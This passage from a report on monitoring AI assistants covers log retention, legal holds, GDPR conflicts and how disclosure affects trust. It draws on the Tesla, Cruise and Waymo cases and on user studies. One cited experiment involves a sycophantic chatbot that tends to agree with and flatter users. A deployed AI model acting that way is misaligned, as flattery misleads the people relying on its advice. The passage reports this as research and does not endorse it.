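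Within minutes of the crash, the car sent a record of it to Tesla's servers and deleted its own copy, The Washington Post reported in August 2025. Tesla told the plaintiffs for years that it did not have the key data. An expert they hired then recovered traces of the record from the car's computer, and Tesla's servers turned out to still have a copy. Tesla called this a mistake and denied hiding anything.

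In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. A judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026 (IT之家, *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判*, 2026). Tesla's appeal is pending, and three state attorneys general have asked the appeals court to cancel the award or limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, about $129 million (快科技, *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决*, 2026).

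The jurors heard about the missing data, but their verdict concerned the car's design and Tesla's warnings. Nobody can tell how much of the $200 million award, if any, was a reaction to how Tesla handled the data, so the award doesn't show how much a company would have to pay for losing a log.

The more useful lesson is that an organization should know what records it holds. Tesla's system created, sent and stored the record automatically, yet the company's representatives said it did not exist. The housing agency could avoid this by keeping an up-to-date list of every place that receives a copy of a conversation, including backups, test systems and the vendor. The plaintiffs found the record only because the car's hardware had kept traces and they could afford an expert to look for them. A housing applicant has no such device to examine, so without a log she may have only screenshots.

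### Promises to delete and duties to keep

OpenAI promises users that it will normally remove deleted ChatGPT conversations within 30 days. The preservation order prevented it from keeping that promise to users who had no part in the copyright dispute, and the court refused to let a user who objected join the case. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* describes a growing tension in these orders between transparency and data privacy.

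EU data protection law resolves part of the conflict. Under Article 17 of the GDPR, a person's right to have their data erased does not apply where an organisation needs the data to bring or defend legal claims, or where EU or national law requires it to keep them. A US court order does not by itself count as such a requirement, so a company operating in both the EU and the US can face conflicting duties.

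Article 18 suggests a compromise. When the agency no longer needs an applicant's data, she can ask it to keep them for a legal claim and stop using them for other purposes. A legal hold should work the same way for everyone else whose data it covers. The agency would store their records apart from the ordinary log, where neither its analysts nor its fraud team could search them.

The agency also needs to correct its notice, in which it promises to keep messages "for 12 months, or longer if you complain or appeal". A legal claim by someone else could also require it to keep a conversation. A more accurate version would be "for 12 months, or longer if we find a serious mistake, if you complain or appeal, or if a legal claim requires it."

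### How long the housing agency should keep its log

The table compares four retention periods for a service with 100,000 conversations a day: the vendor's 30 days, the AI Act's minimum of six months, and two longer periods. It assumes that nobody orders a legal hold.

| Kept for | Conversations stored at any time | Complaint after five weeks | Claim after eight months | Claim after two and a half years |
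|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 3 million | Deleted | Deleted | Deleted |
| Six months | 18 million | Available | Deleted | Deleted |
| 12 months | 36.5 million | Available | Available | Deleted |
| Three years | 110 million | Available | Available | Available |

A thirty-day retention period is too short even for an applicant who has a month to appeal and complains a week late. Six months would still be too short for the woman who lost her home. Keeping records for three years would help most claimants, but a single leak could then expose 110 million conversations about people's income, health and relationships.

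Even keeping records for three years would not cover every case, because the Directive's three-year limit for bringing a claim starts only when the claimant knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was responsible. Her right to claim normally ends ten years after the product came onto the market, or 25 years if an injury took a long time to appear. Time limits for other claims depend on national law.

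The agency can keep different records for different periods. In June, its reviewers confirmed 2,673 harmful conversations. At that rate, if it kept only the confirmed ones for three years, it would store about 96,000, less than a thousandth of the full three-year log. The three years should start when the agency tells the applicant about the mistake, because she may not know of it until then.

This protects only people whose problems the monitoring found. The detector misses about 13 harmful conversations a day, and their records would be deleted after 12 months unless the applicant complained first. That is a reason to keep the whole log for 12 months instead of six.

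### A workable legal hold

For the housing agency, a legal hold could follow these steps:

1. Staff tell one named person on the same day about any confirmed serious mistake, complaint of harm, lawyer's letter or question from a regulator.
2. Within one working day, that person stops the deletion of the relevant records and asks the vendor to do the same. If an applicant complains on day 28, the vendor's copy has two days left.
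3. The hold covers her whole record, other conversations with the same mistake, the reviewers' notes, staff messages about the fault, and the versions of the model, instructions and detectors in use.
4. If the dispute is about how common the mistake was, the agency also keeps a random sample of the other conversations. It tells the other side how it drew the sample before deletion of the rest resumes, so that they can object in time.
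5. The agency copies the records to a separate store, checks them against the hashes its auditor holds, and logs every access.
6. Every three months, a lawyer checks whether the hold is still necessary and no wider than it has to be. When the claim and any appeal are over, the lawyer ends the hold in writing, and the agency deletes whatever has passed its normal retention period.

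## What secrecy and disclosure do to trust

Most applicants will never see the housing agency's log. They decide whether to follow the assistant's advice based on a notice, a headline or their last conversation with it. A well-worded notice can therefore win their trust even when the assistant is no safer, and they may not notice when better monitoring does make it safer.

### Trust and warranted trust

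Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls trust warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, meaning that a change in trustworthiness would change how much people trust the system. People misuse a system when they trust it more than it deserves, and miss out on its help when they trust it less.

Suppose two agencies show the same notice to applicants who use their AI assistants: "Our safety team monitors every conversation." One agency's detector catches 90% of harmful answers and the other's catches 10%. Applicants can't see how well the detectors work, so the notice raises their trust in both assistants equally. The extra trust is unwarranted even at the better agency, because it would be just as high if the detector were bad.

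*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) explains that researchers usually test for warranted trust by varying how reliable a system is and measuring how much people rely on it. In a related study, *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants chose an answer, saw an AI system's suggestion and could then switch. In 3,544 cases where participants disagreed with the AI, they switched 48% of the time when it was right and 34% when it was wrong, so they could tell good suggestions from bad ones, but not very well.

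If a badge reading "safety-monitored" made people switch to the AI's answer 20 percentage points more often, whether the AI was right or wrong, the effect would be easy to misread. In 100 disagreements, with the AI right in half of them, the badge would produce ten more switches to a right answer and ten more to a wrong one. A company that measured only how often people followed its AI would report a large rise in trust.

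### Does a monitoring notice raise trust?

Gillespie and colleagues surveyed about 17,000 people in 17 countries for a 2023 report, and three in four said they would be more willing to trust AI systems if assurance mechanisms were in place. These included monitoring a system's accuracy, as well as codes of conduct and independent ethics boards. But the question was hypothetical, and almost nobody has a reason to say that oversight would make them trust a system less.

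Experiments that test monitoring notices are hard to find, and the closest recent evidence is about labels on AI systems in general. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), participants discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that tended to agree with them. Some saw no label, some were told only that they were talking to an AI, and others were warned about the chatbot's flattery or its possible effects.

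The plain statement did not measurably change how people saw the chatbot. The flattery warning lowered trust in its morals by 0.18 standard deviations, which puts the average warned participant below about 57% of the unwarned ones. Trust in its performance fell by 0.11. These effects are small, and the labels reduced the chatbot's influence on people even less. A reassuring notice about monitoring might work differently from a warning about flattery. Still, the experiment is a reason not to judge a notice by how people say they feel about the system.

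The housing agency could test its notice by randomly showing applicants one of two versions and counting how many who received wrong advice called to check it before a correction arrived. Reviewers confirm about 89 harmful conversations a day, so each version would get about 44. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in such calls from 20% to 15%, the agency would need roughly 900 cases per version, which would take about three weeks to collect. The agency would also count calls from people who received correct advice. If a notice reduces both kinds of call equally, it only makes people less careful.

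### Do people hold back when they are watched?

The best evidence that surveillance changes what people look up predates chatbots. In 2016, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney published a study of Wikipedia traffic before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US government. Views of 48 articles related to terrorism had been rising, but they dropped suddenly after the revelations and then continued to fall. Other events could have contributed, but the timing is hard to explain without the revelations.

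A 2014 experiment by Lucas, Gratch and colleagues comes closer to the assistant's situation. They had people answer health-screening questions from an animated interviewer, telling some that a computer controlled it and others that a person did. Those who believed they were talking to a computer reported less fear of disclosing things about themselves, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose. This suggests that "staff may read your messages" could matter more to applicants than "software checks your messages", although a person who controls the conversation is more intrusive than one who might read it later.

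Recent studies of chatbots rely on people's descriptions of their fears, so they provide examples but no effect size. For *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), researchers interviewed women who had used chatbots for questions about sexual and reproductive health. Nine worried that the government could see such conversations, including ones about abortion, and some thought that certain words or locations might trigger a flag. Other participants did not consider the subject especially sensitive.

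Some people leave things out of their chatbot conversations because they worry about who might read them. In Reddit posts analysed in *I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night* (2025), users worried that developers could read their conversations about mental health. One described talking about feelings in general terms and avoiding details. By contrast, the participants in *A Conditional Companion* (2026), who had mental health disorders and used chatbots, hardly discussed privacy. Neither study could show how many people avoid chatbots because of monitoring, since both looked at people who used chatbots anyway.

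An applicant who tells a benefits assistant "my situation has changed" instead of "my partner moved out after the police came" may get advice that is correct for a different situation. The agency's detector would probably not flag the answer, because it fits the question. When applicants censor themselves, the monitoring results can therefore look better even as the service gets worse.

*Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) recommends rules that limit the data chatbot companies collect, so that users have less to fear and are not left to protect themselves.

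### Does openness about errors cost trust?

People rely less on a tool after seeing it fail. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants bid money to use an AI diagram-drawing tool after seeing it make one, three or five errors. The average bids were $0.27, $0.24 and $0.21, respectively. Errors on easy tasks did not reduce the bids more than errors on hard ones.

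The fall from $0.27 to $0.21 is 22%. At least some of the lost trust had been unwarranted, because a tool that makes more errors is worth less, though a company might blame the fall on openness. Participants saw the errors for themselves, so the experiment can't show what happens when a company admits an error that users would otherwise have missed.

An apology does not always restore trust either. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) examines reactions to chatbots that apologised for different kinds of mistake. When the chatbot had made something up, people said in about 20% of the coded responses that their future trust would depend on how it performed, and in almost 18% they expressed a loss of trust. When the chatbot had given a biased answer, people treated the error as minor in 40% of responses. The housing agency should therefore not assume that applicants will judge a mistake by the harm it does.

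In 13 experiments reported in a 2025 paper by Schilke and Reimann, people had less trust in professionals, students and companies that disclosed their use of AI than in those that kept quiet about it. Trust fell further when somebody else exposed the use. The paper is about AI use in general, not monitoring or errors, but the pattern would explain why a company might be tempted to keep quiet if it expects never to get caught.

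Medicine has longer experience with disclosure. In 2001, the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation where care had been poor. A 2010 study by Kachalia and colleagues found that new claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits and other encounters. The study had no comparison group, and patients may decide not to sue for reasons other than trust. Still, the finding is evidence against the fear that admitting errors must lead to many more claims, at least when the admission comes with compensation.

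On this evidence, disclosing an error usually reduces trust somewhat at first. Whether disclosure later restores any of that trust is less certain, and probably depends on what the organisation does about the error.

### What Cruise left out

Cruise, majority-owned by General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over without detecting that she was underneath, and dragged her about six metres.

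A 45-second video of the whole event was available by 2:14 the next morning, and more than 100 Cruise employees had been told about the dragging by the time the company briefed government officials that day. Staff planned to play the video for regulators and let it "speak for itself". Connection problems interrupted it in several meetings, and nobody mentioned the dragging. These details come from the law firm Quinn Emanuel's investigation report, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities commission.

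A regulator can have a complete record without being told the most important fact in it. Cruise sent the full video to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, the same day. But the company left the dragging out of its written reports on 3 and 11 October and first described it on 3 November, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) learned of the dragging from another agency and received the video ten days after its briefing.

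| Authority | Consequence for Cruise |
|---|---|
| California DMV, October 2023 | Suspension of its permit to operate driverless vehicles |
| California utilities commission, June 2024 | $112,500 |
| NHTSA, September 2024 | $1.5 million, and regular reports on mileage, software updates, traffic violations and safety for at least two years |
| Federal prosecutors, November 2024 | $500,000, and a three-year agreement that lets them prosecute if Cruise breaks its terms |

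The California Public Utilities Commission's (CPUC) penalty for Cruise was the maximum, $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which the company withheld information, Claims Journal (2024) reported. Cruise had first offered $75,000, and the commission had asked in a ruling why it should not pay more.

The three payments total about $2.1 million. Losing permission to operate was far more serious. According to a California State Assembly paper, Cruise lost its permits for driverless passenger service and driverless testing. In December 2024, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business and expected to save more than $1 billion a year (GM, 2024). GM cited the time and money needed to expand and growing competition, not the crash, so it is unknown how much the crash contributed to the decision.

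Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and a fixation on correcting early news reports that had wrongly blamed Cruise for the first collision. The law firm, which was working for Cruise and GM and had not interviewed any regulators, found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. The charge doesn't prove that the firm was lenient, since a company may accept a charge to avoid a trial, but someone who read only the firm's report would have reached a milder conclusion.

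### What Waymo publishes

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, publishes crash figures for its driverless taxis. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo estimates that human drivers in the same areas have 3.77 per million miles, which makes Waymo's rate 82% lower.

Outsiders can check much of this. The crash counts come from reports that federal rules require, and Waymo offers the data for download. The human figure includes a correction for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. A sceptic can remove that correction, which lowers the human rate to about 2.56 and reduces Waymo's advantage, but only to 74%.

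The figures have limits that matter for what happened next. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers also excludes freeways, and driving into a closed lane without hitting anything doesn't count as a crash.

On 11 November 2026, the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways. It cited an "imminent hazard" from cars repeatedly entering active construction zones, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Three cars had recently driven into a closure near Burlingame, and another appeared to try to get around a highway patrol traffic break. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and to a recall, which CBS News reported in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

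Waymo then paused freeway driving nationwide. It had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Later that month, it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles over closed freeway lanes and failures to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

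A reader of Waymo's crash page could have correctly concluded that its cars injured fewer people on city streets than human drivers do. But the page contained no warning of the danger to construction workers on Route 101. The DMV acted on that specific danger and let Waymo keep driving elsewhere in the state.

### Why two companies cannot settle it

Many differences other than openness may explain why Waymo kept most of its permission to operate while Cruise, which hid the truth, lost everything. Cruise's vehicle had badly injured a woman. Waymo had a longer safety record by 2026, and regulators had three more years of experience with driverless cars. Any of these could explain the milder response to Waymo.

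Causation may also run the other way, because a company with good crash figures has more reason to publish them. A regulator's order is also a poor measure of public trust. David Zuby of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety predicts on Waymo's website that its transparency will "foster public trust", but his prediction isn't evidence that it has. A better test would cover many operators and survey riders in each city on how much they trusted the cars, before and after a rule forced the operators to publish.

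The Cruise case is stronger evidence for a narrower claim, that concealment can lead a regulator to withdraw permission. When the DMV suspended Cruise's permit, it wrote that the omission hindered its ability to evaluate the safety of the company's vehicles. Because the DMV gave concealment as a reason, this claim doesn't depend on a comparison with Waymo.

### What professional buyers ask

A buyer such as the housing agency has more power than an applicant because it can refuse to sign. It would usually send the supplier a questionnaire before buying. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, published one for AI suppliers in 2025, based on a list of 243 controls that includes logging and monitoring. Suppliers can fill it in themselves, so the buyer still has to check what they disclose. Model contract clauses for EU public buyers of high-risk AI go further and include event logs and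 a right to audit.

Suppliers often reply with certificates. Two are common:

- A SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines controls over matters such as security and confidentiality. A Type 1 report covers their design on one date, and a Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period of months.
- An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which confirms that an organisation has a management system for AI that meets an international standard. The standard expects the organisation to monitor its AI systems, but sets no minimum recall.

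The agency's questions about monitoring go beyond both:

| Buyer's question | Do the certificates answer it? | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who can open our conversations? | Often, in a SOC 2 Type 2 report | The full report, with the exceptions the auditor found |
| What share of our traffic do your detectors examine? | No | Daily counts that match the agency's own |
| How many problems do they miss? | No | A test with cases that the agency's auditor plants |
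| Will you tell us before the model changes? | They may show that a process exists, not that we will hear of it | A contract clause with a notice period |
| Does the certificate cover the product we are buying? | Only if the buyer reads its scope | A written confirmation that names the product |

A certificate can even be a bad sign if it is easy to get. In a 2011 study, the economist Benjamin Edelman found that websites with a TRUSTe privacy seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Dubious sites presumably had more need of a seal. In 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission accused TRUSTe of skipping its promised annual checks more than 1,000 times, and the company settled for $200,000.

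SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 audits are more demanding than that seal was, and they can help a small agency rule out suppliers with no orderly process. But a purchasing officer with 30 questions to resolve may accept the certificate as the answer to all of them.

### Which disclosures help

*Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) offers two conditions that are useful for judging a disclosure. The information has to reflect the quality people want to know about, and their trust has to rise and fall with that quality. The claim "We monitor around the clock" fails both, because it would still be true if the detector stopped finding anything.

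| Disclosure | What it lets someone do | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| "We take safety seriously" | Nothing | Only reassures |
| Coverage of 99%, without recall | Rule out a supplier that checks very little | Mostly reassures |
| A certificate | Rule out a supplier with no process | Helps buyers a little |
| Recall with its uncertainty, confirmed by an auditor | Compare suppliers, or decide how much extra checking to pay for | Helps buyers and regulators |
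| Error rates by topic | Check the answers most likely to be wrong | Helps applicants and caseworkers |
| A prompt correction to the person affected | Undo the mistake | Helps most |

Error rates by topic deserve more attention than they get. Suppose the housing assistant has 100,000 conversations a day and gives harmful advice in 0.1% of them, but in 2% of the 1,000 about a partner moving out. If everyone called to confirm the advice, staff would take 100,000 calls to catch 100 mistakes. If only the people asking about a partner moving out called, staff would catch 20 mistakes, at 50 calls each instead of 1,000. The other applicants could skip the call and rely on advice that is almost always right.

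The warning should appear in the answer itself, beside a phone number, because few applicants will read a monthly report. The labels in the flattery experiment did little to change people's behaviour, so the agency should also count how many of those 1,000 people call. If most don't, it can send their questions straight to a caseworker.
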